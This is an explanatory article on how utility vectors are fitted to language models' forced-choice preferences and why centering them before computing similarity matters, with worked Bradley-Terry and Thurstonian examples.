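# Normalizing fitted utility vectors before comparing language models' preferences

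## From pairwise choices to a vector of utilities

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will usually answer when asked which of two situations they would prefer. Researchers use these answers to measure a model's preferences. They write short descriptions of a few dozen or a few hundred states of the world, ask the model to choose between them two at a time, and then search for a set of numbers, one per description, that accounts for the choices. Each number is a utility, the term in economics and decision theory for how strongly a chooser favors something. The list of utilities, in a fixed order, is the model's utility vector. Researchers can then measure how similar different models' vectors are, and some have reported on that basis that larger models have more similar preferences.

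Normalizing a fitted list of utilities means subtracting one constant from every utility, or dividing them all by one positive number, before computing a similarity score. This can move the score from near one to near zero, because some features of a fitted list come from the fitting procedure rather than the model's choices.

"Preference" here means only a model's tendency to choose one thing over another when asked. The arithmetic does not depend on whether the model wants anything.

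### Asking for choices

An outcome is a described state of the world. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 outcomes and presented them to 23 models. Several later papers copy the paper's procedure. In one outcome the model receives a kayak, in another an asteroid devastates the Earth, and in a third some AIs gain citizenship in Japan. The prompt labels two outcomes A and B, asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" and tells the model to reply with a single letter. This format is a forced choice because it doesn't let the model answer "neither" or "both equally".

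Asking the model to score each outcome from 1 to 9 would take far fewer questions, but models use such scales badly. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) had models rate political texts and found that the scores clustered on a few numbers. One Llama model, for example, gave most campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity. Pairwise comparisons produced better measurements than these raw scores, though averaging over the probabilities that the model gave to each possible score did better still. Questionnaires written for people have a similar weakness. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier work in which models' answers to them shifted with the language of the prompt, the order of the questions and the response format.

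The method is much older than language models. In his 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, the psychologist Louis Thurstone described a single observer who compares handwriting specimens, weights, or shades of gray two at a time and cannot call them equal. The observer judges each pair often enough to yield a proportion. Thurstone later put the law to what he called a severe test in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*, using a task similar to those researchers now give language models.

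A single answer per pair is not enough for a language model either, partly because an option's position can sway the answer. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, a choice between $3,000 and a car, it replied "A" whichever option came first. It chose $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. They interpreted the constant "A" as the model's way of expressing indifference when the format forbids it. In support, they showed that utilities fitted to answers averaged over both orders predicted withheld choices markedly better than utilities fitted without the averaging. That is decent evidence for their interpretation, but whether or not it is right, each pair should be asked in both orders and the answers pooled, so that a model that always replies "A" comes out at 50–50.

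Pooling can, however, make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model would choose x over y 73 percent of the time if position had no effect, but a bias toward option A raises this to 95 percent when x comes first and lowers it to 27 percent when x comes second. The pooled figure is 61 percent, which still favors x, but by less than the original 73 percent.

The other reason for repeating a question is that a language model draws its words at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce "A" one time and "B" the next. Researchers treat that variation as information. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) wrote 144 short descriptions of how an AI might behave toward learners and put all 10,296 possible pairs to the model GPT-5.1 ten times each, five times in each order. The choice probability of x over y is the number of times the model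 chose x, divided by ten. If x won seven times, P(x over y) is 0.7 and P(y over x) is 0.3.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used four wordings of each question and both orders of the options. They also replaced "A" and "B" with random labels, in case a model tends to choose a particular letter.

A set of n outcomes has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of questions grows quickly. Fifty outcomes make 1,225 pairs, and Trhlik and colleagues could ask about each pair twenty times. Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, which would require about 2.5 million answers at the same rate. Mazeika and colleagues therefore asked about only some of the pairs. They started with a random selection, fitted provisional utilities, and then favored pairs of outcomes that had similar provisional utilities and had appeared in few comparisons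 so far.

### Two formulas for a choice

To get from choice probabilities to utilities, a researcher needs a rule that connects them. Two are in common use.

The Bradley-Terry model works with log-odds. The odds of choosing x over y are the probability of choosing x divided by the probability of choosing y, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. The model sets them equal to the difference between two utilities:

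log [P(x over y) / P(y over x)] = u(x) − u(y)

Here u(x) is the utility of x and u(y) the utility of y. Solving for the probability gives

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(x) − u(y)))

where e is the constant 2.718. Take u(x) = 1.5 and u(y) = 0.5. The difference is 1, e^−1 is 0.368, and the probability is 1/1.368, or 0.73. When the two utilities are equal the formula gives 0.5, and as the difference grows the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

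The Thurstonian model tells a small story about where the inconsistency comes from. The utility of an outcome is not a fixed number but a normal random variable, the familiar bell curve. Every time the question comes up, each of the two outcomes gets a fresh draw from its own curve, and the higher draw wins. This leads to

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²))

The symbols μx and μy are the means of the two curves, and σx and σy are their standard deviations, which measure how widely the draws for each outcome scatter. Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal curve, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, falls below z. If μx = 1, μy = 0, σx = 0.6 and σy = 0.8, the square root is 1 and the probability is Φ(1), about 0.84. If the means stay the same but the curves widen to σx = 2 and σy = 1, the square root rises to about 2.24 and the probability drops to Φ(0.45),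 about 0.67. Thurstone had in mind wider curves for ambiguous specimens, which strike the same observer differently on different days.

If all outcomes share the same σ, the choice probability in both models depends only on the difference between two numbers. The models differ in the curve that turns this difference into a probability, as Cattelan (2012) explains in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*. Her example uses 303 students in Vienna who said where they would rather spend a semester abroad. The fitted values were 0.982 for London and 0.561 for Paris, so the predicted probability of choosing London over Paris is Φ(0.421), or 0.66. In the raw data, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. Splitting those 26 evenly, as the fit did, gives London 199 of 303, which is also 0.66.

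*Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) justifies its use of the Bradley-Terry model partly on the grounds that the model's estimates are nearly identical to those of the equal-σ Thurstonian model. The estimates have nearly the same pattern, but their units differ. A Bradley-Terry difference of 1 means a choice probability of 0.73, whereas in Cattelan's version of the Thurstonian formula a difference of about 0.62 gives the same probability.

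### From the formula to the vector

A program fits the utilities by adjusting them until the formula makes the recorded choices as probable as possible. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. Autenrieth's version minimizes the discrepancy between predicted and observed probabilities, which has the same aim. If an outcome wins all its comparisons, its best-fitting utility is infinite, but Cattelan describes corrections that keep the estimate finite.

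The fit gives one utility per outcome. With a Thurstonian fit, researchers usually take the means μ as the utilities and ignore the σ's. For 500 outcomes, 500 utilities replace up to 124,750 choice probabilities, which is possible only because the formula constrains how the probabilities for different pairs relate. Under Bradley-Terry, for example, a model that chooses x over y and y over z with probability 0.73 each must choose x over z with probability 0.88, because the two utility differences of 1 add up to 2.

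Real choices largely obey such constraints, judging by how well fitted utilities predict which of two outcomes a model will pick. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities for seven recent models in four subject areas and tested them on pairs left out of the fit. The utilities predicted the choice correctly 94.4 percent of the time on average, and 88.9 percent in the worst of the 28 combinations of model and subject area.

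Predicting the winner is a lenient test, though, since fitted utilities can predict the favorite correctly in nearly every pair and still give the wrong probabilities. Chawla and colleagues applied a stricter test. Under Bradley-Terry, a model that usually chooses x over y and y over z must choose x over z at least as often as it makes the more frequent of those two choices. They tested seven open-weight models on jokes, moral dilemmas and two kinds of factual comparison, and in nearly all cases the violations were too large for sampling noise to explain. They propose that each model's answers mix several internally consistent orderings.

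A Thurstonian model with a separate σ for every outcome can avoid part of this criticism. A very large σ for z pulls the probability of x over z toward one half, which breaks the rule without any second ordering. But no choice of σ's can produce a cycle, because in both formulas the outcome with the higher utility wins more than half the time. Chawla and colleagues found such cycles. When a runaway car had to hit someone, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b sacrificed a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single list of utilities can reproduce all three choices, so a utility vector is a summary that is right about most pairs and wrong about some.

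The fitted vector also summarizes choices made under a particular kind of prompt. Trhlik and colleagues presented the same 50 outcomes to five models, either in a bare question or as part of a task such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order stayed similar across settings, but on average 61 percent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of them. Zhou and Ackerman found no sign that the utilities act as incentives. They told models that good work would bring about a particular outcome, then had judges compare work done for high-ranked and low-ranked outcomes. The judges preferred the work done for high-ranked outcomes 51.2 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Two similar vectors are therefore evidence that two models answer such questions alike, but only indirect evidence about their other behavior.

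### Two models and five outcomes

A small example is enough to show everything that can go wrong in a comparison. Take five outcomes, a to e, and two language models that have each answered many forced-choice questions about all ten pairs. A Bradley-Terry fit gives these utility vectors, with the outcomes in the order a, b, c, d, e:

M1 = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2)

M2 = (1, −2, 0, 2, −1)

The first model ranks the outcomes in alphabetical order. The second puts d on top, then a, c and e, with b at the bottom. Any gap between two entries of the same vector converts into a choice probability:

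| Choice | Gap in M1 | Probability, first model | Gap in M2 | Probability, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 1 | 0.73 | 3 | 0.95 |
| a over e | 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.88 |
| b over d | 2 | 0.88 | −4 | 0.02 |

Both models favor a over b, the second more strongly. They disagree about b and d. If asked to choose between those two 100 times, the first model would choose b about 88 times and the second about twice. Overall, the models favor the same outcome in five of the ten pairs and disagree on the rest.

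Comparing models one pair of outcomes at a time is practical for five outcomes, but not for 500, or for the 253 pairings of 23 models. Mazeika and colleagues instead worked directly with the vectors and computed one similarity score for each pairing of models. The score measures how alike two lists of numbers are, entry by entry, with the same outcome in the same position in both.

The table above uses only gaps within a vector, but a similarity score may also depend on the entries themselves, which vary with where the fitting program put zero and what size of unit it used. Some differences between M1 and M2 may therefore come from the fitting convention rather than from what the two models prefer.

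## Establishing what the fit leaves undetermined

Adding 10 to every entry of M1 gives (12, 11, 10, 9, 8). The gap between a and b is still 1, so the Bradley-Terry formula still predicts a 0.73 probability of choosing a over b, and its predictions for the other nine pairs are also unchanged. Collecting more of the model's choices therefore can't distinguish the two vectors. A quantity is identified if the choice probabilities determine its value. The gap between a and b is identified, but the first entry of M1 is not.

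### When the noise serves as the unit

In the Bradley-Terry model, adding the same constant to every utility is the only change that leaves the predictions the same. The choices between d and e determine only the gap u(d) − u(e), so once we pick a number for u(e), we know u(d). The choices between c and d then give u(c), and so on up to a. Starting from a different number shifts every utility by the same constant. Doubling M1 to (4, 2, 0, −2, −4) does change the predictions. The gap between a and b becomes 2, and the predicted probability of choosing a over b becomes 0.88. If the language model chooses a over b 73 percent of the time, enough answers will show that the doubled vector is wrong.

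Choices can fix the size of a unit because the formula includes an assumption about noise. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) derives both choice models from random noise around each outcome's utility. Noise that follows a standard Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a longer tail on the right, gives the Bradley-Terry model, and normal noise gives the Thurstonian model. The standard Gumbel distribution has a standard deviation of about 1.28. This value is assumed, not estimated from the data, so one Bradley-Terry unit is always about 0.78 standard deviations of the assumed noise.

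A Thurstonian model works the same way once someone fixes σ. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, wanted to know whether a training method made models' preferences less consistent. They fitted 500 items from 12,500 comparisons with every σ set to 1, which turns the formula into

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy)/√2)

Each probability again determines exactly one gap, so only the shift is free. Setting every σ to 3 instead of 1 would have made every μ three times as large and left the probabilities unchanged.

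However, "σ = 1" does not always mean the same unit. Wang, Pan and Yan (2025), in *Moment estimation in paired comparison models with a growing number of subjects*, also set σ to 1, but their σ describes the noise in the difference between two items, so their formula has no √2. A gap of 1 means a probability of 0.76 in Nutter and colleagues' units and 0.84 in Wang, Pan and Yan's.

Econometricians still say that utilities are known only "up to scale", even for models like Bradley-Terry. The econometrics text *Chapter 3 Static Discrete Choice Models* explains that choice probabilities stay the same if everything, including the noise, is multiplied by a positive number. If one chooser's utilities are twice as far apart as another's and its noise is also twice as wide, the two make the same choices equally often, and a Bradley-Terry fit gives them the same vector. Choices therefore determine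 only the ratio of utility to noise. If one language model's vector is twice as long as another's, its preferences may be twice as strong or its noise half as wide, and we cannot tell which from the choices.

Fixing the unit also depends on knowing the shape of the noise. *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) leaves that shape unspecified, and in its model both the shift and the scale are free until the analyst adds constraints.

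Mazeika and colleagues describe a still looser kind of uniqueness, in which a utility function is unique "up to monotonic transformations", meaning that its values can change in any way that preserves their order. This is correct for a bare ranking, where (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (100, 3, 2, 1, 0) are equivalent, but not for utilities fitted to choice probabilities, where the second vector would be wrong if the first were right.

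### When each outcome has its own noise

Mazeika and colleagues' fit has a separate σ for every outcome, so its scale is undetermined too. If we multiply every μ and every σ by the same positive number k, the numerator of the Thurstonian formula becomes k(μx − μy), the denominator becomes k√(σx² + σy²), and k cancels. Multiplying the earlier example by ten gives means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 6 and 8, and the probability is still Φ(10/10), or 0.84.

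Mazeika and colleagues estimated 1,000 parameters, a mean and a variance for each of 500 outcomes, from 8,965 pairs of outcomes. The choices can determine at most 998 of those parameters. The other two correspond to the zero and the unit of the utility scale, which have to be set separately.

Under Bradley-Terry, a long vector means the model chooses consistently. But with free σ's, the length of the μ vector is uninformative by itself, because a fit with μ's of 200 and σ's of 100 gives the same choice probabilities as one with μ's of 2 and σ's of 1.

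With very few outcomes, the fit leaves even more undetermined. Three outcomes give three choice probabilities but six parameters, and four parameters remain after removing the shift and the scale. Five outcomes give ten probabilities for eight remaining parameters, so M1 and M2 are about as small as vectors can be for this kind of fit. Some psychological models also allow correlated noise between items, which requires further constraints. One solution Cattelan lists is to fix the variances of the first and last items at 1 and make the last item's noise independent of all the others.

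### When some outcomes were never compared

So far every outcome has been linked to every other, either directly or through other comparisons. Suppose researchers compared a, b and c with each other, and d with e, but never compared any of the first three with d or e. Then (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and (2, 1, 0, 9, 8) predict every recorded choice equally well, although d is near the bottom of one list and at the top of the other. Each disconnected group can be shifted independently without changing the fit and, if the σ's are free, rescaled independently too. Subtracting the mean of the whole vector does not fix this because it shifts both groups by the same amount.

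A researcher can test for undetermined shifts by drawing a graph with one point per outcome and a line for every pair that the model answered. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) uses the graph's Laplacian, a matrix with each outcome's number of comparisons on the diagonal and the negative of each pair's number of comparisons elsewhere. If the graph is connected, the matrix has only one zero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector has the same number in every position, which corresponds to adding the same constant to every utility. Each additional disconnected group adds another zero eigenvalue and another free shift.

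The comparison graph can be disconnected when researchers ask about only some of the pairs. The adaptive procedure of Mazeika and colleagues starts with a random graph in which each outcome appears in two pairs. With 500 outcomes, such a graph usually consists of several separate rings, so the first provisional utilities cannot be compared across rings. By the end, each outcome appears in about 36 pairs on average, and the graph is very unlikely to be disconnected.

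Weak links are a milder form of the same problem. If a single pair joins two large groups, the estimated distance between the groups depends on the twenty answers about that pair. *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* (2026) relates the estimation error to how efficiently information travels through the comparison graph, so a connected graph can still give poor estimates.

### Conventions that fill the gap

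A fitting program has to output a specific vector, so it needs a convention to set whatever the choices don't determine. The table shows M1 under five such conventions.

| Convention | M1 as printed | How to recognize it |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities sum to zero | (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | The mean is 0 |
| Outcome e is the reference | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | The same outcome is exactly 0 for every model |
| Rescaled to the unit interval | (1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25, 0) | The lowest entry is 0 and the highest is 1 |
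| Standardized | (1.41, 0.71, 0, −0.71, −1.41) | The mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 1 |
| Strengths that sum to one | (0.64, 0.23, 0.09, 0.03, 0.01) | Every entry is positive and the total is 1 |

The sum-to-zero rule and the reference rule are special cases of a more general rule. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) allows any rule that sets a weighted sum of the utilities to zero, provided the weights do not add up to zero. Adding c to every utility changes the weighted sum by c times the total of the weights, so exactly one shift satisfies the rule. Equal weights give the sum-to-zero rule, and putting all the weight on one outcome gives the reference rule. A drawback of the reference rule is that any error in the reference outcome's estimated utility carries over into every other entry.

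Each strength in the last row is e raised to the power of the corresponding utility, divided by the sum of these exponentials. Some software reports Bradley-Terry results in this form, and anyone comparing them with ordinary utilities has to take logarithms first.

Licht and colleagues mention rescaling to the unit interval as an optional last step that does not change the fitted probabilities. This is true only if one accounts for the scaling factor when computing those probabilities. Putting the rescaled gap of 0.25 between a and b directly into the Bradley-Terry formula gives 0.56 instead of 0.73.

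A ridge penalty fixes the zero implicitly. The program subtracts a multiple of the sum of squared utilities from the quantity it maximizes. Among all shifted copies of a vector, the one with mean zero has the smallest sum of squares, so the penalty centers the vector. It also shrinks all the gaps between utilities, more strongly when there are few answers. In a Thurstonian model with free σ's, penalizing only the μ's doesn't fix the scale, because the program can shrink the μ's and σ's together toward zero, which reduces the penalty without worsening the fit. The σ's need their own penalty or constraint.

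Fitting code can also standardize the utilities. For instance, a public reimplementation of the Utility Engineering method subtracts the mean from the μ's, divides them by their standard deviation, and divides each σ² by the square of that standard deviation. The division cancels in the formula, so the predictions stay the same. But a reader who sees only the μ's might mistake their standard deviation of 1 in every model for a finding about the models.

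Papers often do not state their convention. Mazeika and colleagues give the formula and the steps of the fit but do not say how they set the zero or the unit. Their robustness checks offer a clue, since they generate random utilities between −3 and 3 to match the scale of their real ones. Standardized vectors would usually fall in that range, but so would many vectors that are not standardized.

The surest way to find out how a vector was normalized is to read the fitting code. Without the code, a reader can usually tell from the vector's mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum whether it uses a reference outcome, a unit interval or standardization. These statistics won't distinguish a sum-to-zero rule from a ridge penalty, since both give a mean of zero. The next step is to apply each formula to the utility gaps of some pairs with known choice frequencies, preferably between 0.2 and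 0.8. If one formula reproduces the frequencies, it identifies the unit. If the predictions are all too close to one half, a penalty or rescaling after the fit has probably shrunk the vector.

### Temperature changes the scale

Researchers also influence the scale before any fitting, when they choose a sampling temperature. To produce each token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The software divides the logits by the temperature τ, converts the results into probabilities and draws one token. Buchanan and Foster (2026) prove in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is the same as adding Gumbel noise of scale τ to every logit and choosing the token with the highest total. In a forced choice with a one-letter answer, the log-odds of "A" over "B" equal the difference between their logits, divided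 by τ.

Suppose M1 came from answers sampled at a temperature of 1. A different temperature would change the fit, even though the model's internal scores would stay the same. At 0.5 the fit would give (4, 2, 0, −2, −4), and the model would choose a over b 88 percent of the time. At 2 the fit would give (1, 0.5, 0, −0.5, −1), and the model would choose a over b 62 percent of the time.

Buchanan and Foster write each logit as a positive factor κ times a utility, plus a term that all possible answers share. The shared term cancels, just as the shift does, and choices depend on κ and τ only through κ/τ. For open-weight models, they can read the logits and know τ, but this still gives only κ times the utility. Sampling two models at the same temperature is good practice because it removes one difference in scale, but their κ's may still differ.

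Mazeika and colleagues refitted utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini at several temperatures and found correlations above 0.99 between the fitted means. This is expected if temperature mostly rescales the utilities. But Pearson correlation ignores scale, so their test could not have detected a change in scale.

Changing the temperature is an exact rescaling only for a single prompt with a one-token answer. It is no longer exact when results are pooled over both orders of the options. In the earlier example of position bias, the model chose x 95 percent of the time in one order and 27 percent in the other, which pooled to 61 percent. Halving the temperature changes those frequencies to 99.8 and 12 percent, and the pooled figure falls to 56. Without the bias, the same change would have raised the frequency of choosing x from 73 percent to 88. A lower temperature can therefore move some pairs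 toward certainty and others toward 50–50, depending on how strongly position affects each pair, so no single scale factor describes the result.

### Outcomes that always win or always lose

As the temperature approaches zero, the model always gives the answer with the highest logit, so unanimous results become common. They also occur at ordinary temperatures when a preference is strong, and they cause problems for the fit.

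Suppose the first model chooses a over b in twenty out of twenty answers. Under Bradley-Terry, the probability of that record is 0.38 if the utility gap is 3, 0.87 if it is 5, and 0.999 if it is 10. The probability keeps rising as the gap grows, so no value fits best. Other comparisons can limit the gap. If a sometimes loses to c, and c sometimes loses to b, the fit has a finite answer. If a never loses to anything, raising its utility always improves the fit.

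The same can happen to a group of outcomes. If a and b each beat the other some of the time but both always beat c, d and e, the gap between a and b is finite while the gap between the two groups grows without limit. Ford gave the exact condition for Bradley-Terry in 1957, and *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* restates it. If we draw an arrow from x to y whenever the model chose x over y at least once, a finite estimate that is unique up to the shift exists if and only if we can get from every outcome to every other by following arrows. Wang and colleagues show why the condition is necessary for a wider class of models that includes the equal-σ Thurstonian model. If one group wins every comparison with another, the fitted probability of each of those wins would have to be exactly 1, which no finite gap can produce.

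Fits are more likely to leave some utilities undetermined when the list of outcomes mixes gifts with catastrophes, as Mazeika and colleagues' list does. A model may never choose an asteroid impact over any other outcome, and twenty answers per pair are too few to detect a preference that reverses once in a thousand times.

The program still prints a number for such an outcome, but the number depends on the program's settings. Suppose the data contain only a and b, one of them wins all twenty comparisons, and the ridge penalty is a weight times the sum of squared utilities. The gap is then 2.1 with a weight of 1, 3.9 with a weight of 0.1, and 5.8 with a weight of 0.01. Another common fix credits each side with half an extra win, which turns 20–0 into 20.5–0.5 and gives a gap of 3.7. Without either correction, the program keeps widening the gap in ever smaller steps, so the result depends on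 how many steps it takes before stopping. The public reimplementation stops after 2,000 passes through the data by default.

If the code standardizes the vector, an arbitrary value for one outcome affects all the others. Replacing the 2 in M1 with an 8 raises the standard deviation from 1.41 to 3.54. The standardized gap between b and c falls from 0.71 to 0.28, although the model's choices between them have not changed.

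Nutter and colleagues avoid exact unanimity by using the probabilities of the possible answers instead of counting sampled answers. A language model gives every token at least a tiny probability, so no outcome wins with probability exactly 1, though the estimates can still be very large. For researchers who must count answers, *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a graph procedure that completes the analysis even when some estimates do not exist. At a minimum, researchers should list the outcomes that always won or always lost and check whether the similarity score changes much without them.

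### Bradley-Terry and Thurstonian units do not convert

The two choice models also differ for extreme preferences. The table gives the utility gap that produces a given choice probability under each model, with the Thurstonian σ set to 1 for every outcome.

| Choice probability | Bradley-Terry gap | Thurstonian gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.10 | 0.95 | 1.15 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 2.33 | 1.27 |
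| 0.99 | 4.60 | 3.29 | 1.40 |

The two models are not rescalings of each other, because the ratio varies with the strength of the preference. For mild preferences it rises only from 1.13 near even odds to 1.15 at a probability of 0.75, which helps explain why the two models often produce nearly the same pattern of estimates. It grows more for strong preferences because the normal curve has thinner tails than the logistic curve behind Bradley-Terry, so a smaller gap under the normal curve is enough to make choosing the less-preferred option very rare. Strong preferences are common in this field. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o chose its favored option 90.3 percent of the time, averaged over pairs.

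No single factor can therefore convert a Bradley-Terry vector for one language model into the units of a Thurstonian vector for another, and standardizing both does not remove the difference. Converting the gaps one at a time also fails. For example, two adjacent Bradley-Terry gaps of 1.10 each convert to Thurstonian gaps of 0.95, which add up to 1.91 before rounding. But the combined Bradley-Terry gap of 2.20 means a probability of 0.90, which corresponds to a Thurstonian gap of 1.81. No set of utilities can have all three converted gaps. Refitting both language models' recorded choices with the same formula avoids this problem.

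## Centering, and why raw cosine similarity depends on the zero point

Even when we fit two models' choices with the same formula, the zero point of each utility vector is a matter of convention. Cosine similarity, a common way to compare vectors, depends on that zero point. Pearson correlation is cosine similarity computed after subtracting each vector's mean (centering), so it doesn't depend on the zero point.

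### Cosine similarity and Pearson correlation

Take two vectors u and v with n entries each. Their dot product u·v is the sum of the products of matching entries, u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ, and the length |u| is the square root of u·u. Cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Multiplying a vector by a positive number changes its length but not its direction, so it does not affect the cosine similarity.

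Statistics textbooks usually define Pearson correlation as the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations. With ū and v̄ for the means, that is

r(u, v) = (1/n) Σ(uᵢ − ū)(vᵢ − v̄) / √[(1/n) Σ(uᵢ − ū)² · (1/n) Σ(vᵢ − v̄)²]

The two factors of 1/n under the root come out as a single 1/n, which cancels the 1/n in the numerator. This leaves the cosine formula applied to the entries uᵢ − ū and vᵢ − v̄, so Pearson correlation is the cosine similarity of the centered vectors. If both means are already zero, the correlation equals the raw cosine similarity. Adding a constant to every entry of u raises ū by the same constant, so the differences uᵢ − ū and the correlation don't change.

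M1 = (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) and M2 = (1, −2, 0, 2, −1) both have mean zero. Their dot product is 2 − 2 + 0 − 2 + 2 = 0, so their cosine similarity and Pearson correlation are both 0. This fits the earlier count, in which the two models favored the same outcome in five of the ten pairs.

### Moving the zero

The table shows the same two vectors with the zero in different places. Every row predicts exactly the same choices.

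| Zero point | M1 | M2 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | (2, 1, 0, −1, −2) | (1, −2, 0, 2, −1) | 0 |
| Outcome a | (0, −1, −2, −3, −4) | (0, −3, −1, 1, −2) | +0.47 |
| Outcome b | (1, 0, −1, −2, −3) | (3, 0, 2, 4, 1) | −0.47 |
| Outcome d | (3, 2, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, −4, −2, 0, −3) | −0.47 |
| Outcome e | (4, 3, 2, 1, 0) | (2, −1, 1, 3, 0) | +0.47 |
| 10 below the mean | (12, 11, 10, 9, 8) | (11, 8, 10, 12, 9) | +0.98 |

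Depending on the row, a reader would conclude that the models are unrelated, moderately similar, moderately opposed or almost identical.

A short derivation explains the numbers. Let u and v be centered. Setting outcome j to zero subtracts uⱼ from every entry of u and vⱼ from every entry of v, and the new dot product is

Σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ) = Σuᵢvᵢ − vⱼΣuᵢ − uⱼΣvᵢ + n·uⱼ·vⱼ

The two middle terms are zero because the entries of a centered vector sum to zero. The change of reference therefore adds n·uⱼ·vⱼ to the dot product. By the same algebra, it adds n·uⱼ² to the squared length of u and n·vⱼ² to that of v.

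When outcome a is the reference, the dot product rises from 0 to 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. The squared lengths rise from 10 each to 30 and 15, so the cosine similarity is 10/√(30 × 15) ≈ 0.47. The similarity is positive when the reference outcome is above average for both models or below average for both, as with a and e, and negative when it is above average for one and below for the other, as with b and d. Outcome c is average for both models, so using it as the reference changes nothing.

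The same algebra covers any shift. Let p be the mean of u divided by the standard deviation of u, let q be the same ratio for v, and let r be the Pearson correlation. Then

cos(u, v) = (r + pq) / √[(1 + p²)(1 + q²)]

If r is 0 and both means equal their standard deviations, the cosine is 0.5. It rises to 0.8 when the means are two standard deviations and 0.9 when they are three. Even when the preferences are exactly opposite (r = −1), the cosine is 0.8 if p = q = 3. Rescaling to the unit interval has a milder version of this problem, because no entry is negative and so the cosine can't be negative. For example, the cosine between M1 and its own reversal is +0.33.

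Mixing conventions causes the opposite error. Adding 10 to each of M1's utilities gives a vector whose cosine with the original is only 0.14, although the two vectors describe the same choices.

A zero point that moves with model size is the most worrying case for anyone studying whether models' preferences converge. Suppose the correlation between pairs of models is 0.3 at every size, but the reference outcome's utility is further from the average in larger models. If that distance is half a standard deviation for small models and two for large ones, the cosine rises from 0.44 to 0.86. A graph of cosine against model size would then show strong convergence, entirely because of the utility of one outcome.

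### The same problem in learned embeddings

Researchers have run into a similar problem with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program learns for an item, such as a film, to make predictions about it. In a simple recommender system, every user and every film has an embedding, and the dot product of the two predicts how much the user will like the film. Engineers often then use the cosine similarity of two films' embeddings to measure how alike the films are.

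Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that this can give arbitrary results. For one common way of training such a system, we can multiply any coordinate of every user's embedding by a positive number and divide the same coordinate of every film's embedding by that number. The dot products between users and films stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosines between films change. For example, two films at (1, 1) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0. If we double their first coordinate and halve their second, they move to (2, 0.5) and (2, −0.5), and their cosine becomes 0.88. In one special case, Steck and colleagues found factors that make the cosine between any two different items exactly zero.

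They also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Three choices of the free factors, none of them extreme, gave very different results for which items were similar.

The result does not hold for every training method. If training penalizes large user embeddings and large item embeddings separately, the factors are no longer arbitrary and the cosines are unique. Steck and colleagues do not settle whether those unique cosines are the best measure of similarity. A ridge penalty on utilities raises the same doubt, since it picks one zero point without establishing that this point is meaningful.

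*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) replies that the problem is in the training, not the measure. A similarity measure is safe if it stays the same under every change to the vectors that the fit allows, which can be achieved by choosing a suitable measure or by constraining the fit. For embeddings, Bouhsine recommends forcing every vector to length 1 during training. Doing it afterwards doesn't help, because dividing a vector by its length cannot undo scaling each coordinate by a different factor.

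Utility vectors are easier to correct. The arbitrary part is a single constant added to every entry, and centering removes it completely, even long after the fit. For example, M1 and M1 plus 10 are identical after centering.

### Why the mean is the right center for a similarity score

One remedy Steck and colleagues propose is to multiply the embeddings back together and compare the predictions, which do not depend on the free factors. The corresponding method for utilities is to compute the gap u(x) − u(y) for every pair of outcomes in each model, then take the cosine of the two lists of gaps. Adding a constant to all of a model's utilities leaves every gap unchanged, so the result does not depend on the zero point.

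The result is exactly the Pearson correlation. Summed over all pairs,

Σ(uᵢ − uⱼ)(vᵢ − vⱼ) = n Σuᵢvᵢ − (Σuᵢ)(Σvᵢ)

For centered vectors the last term is zero, so the dot product of the gap lists is n times u·v. The squared lengths of the gap lists are n|u|² and n|v|², so n cancels and the gap lists have the same cosine as the centered vectors, which is the Pearson correlation. In the running example, each list has ten gaps, the squares of the gaps sum to 50 for each model, and the products sum to 0, so the cosine is 0. Subtracting the mean is justified because it makes cosine similarity compare the gaps between utilities, which are what a Bradley-Terry fit identifies.

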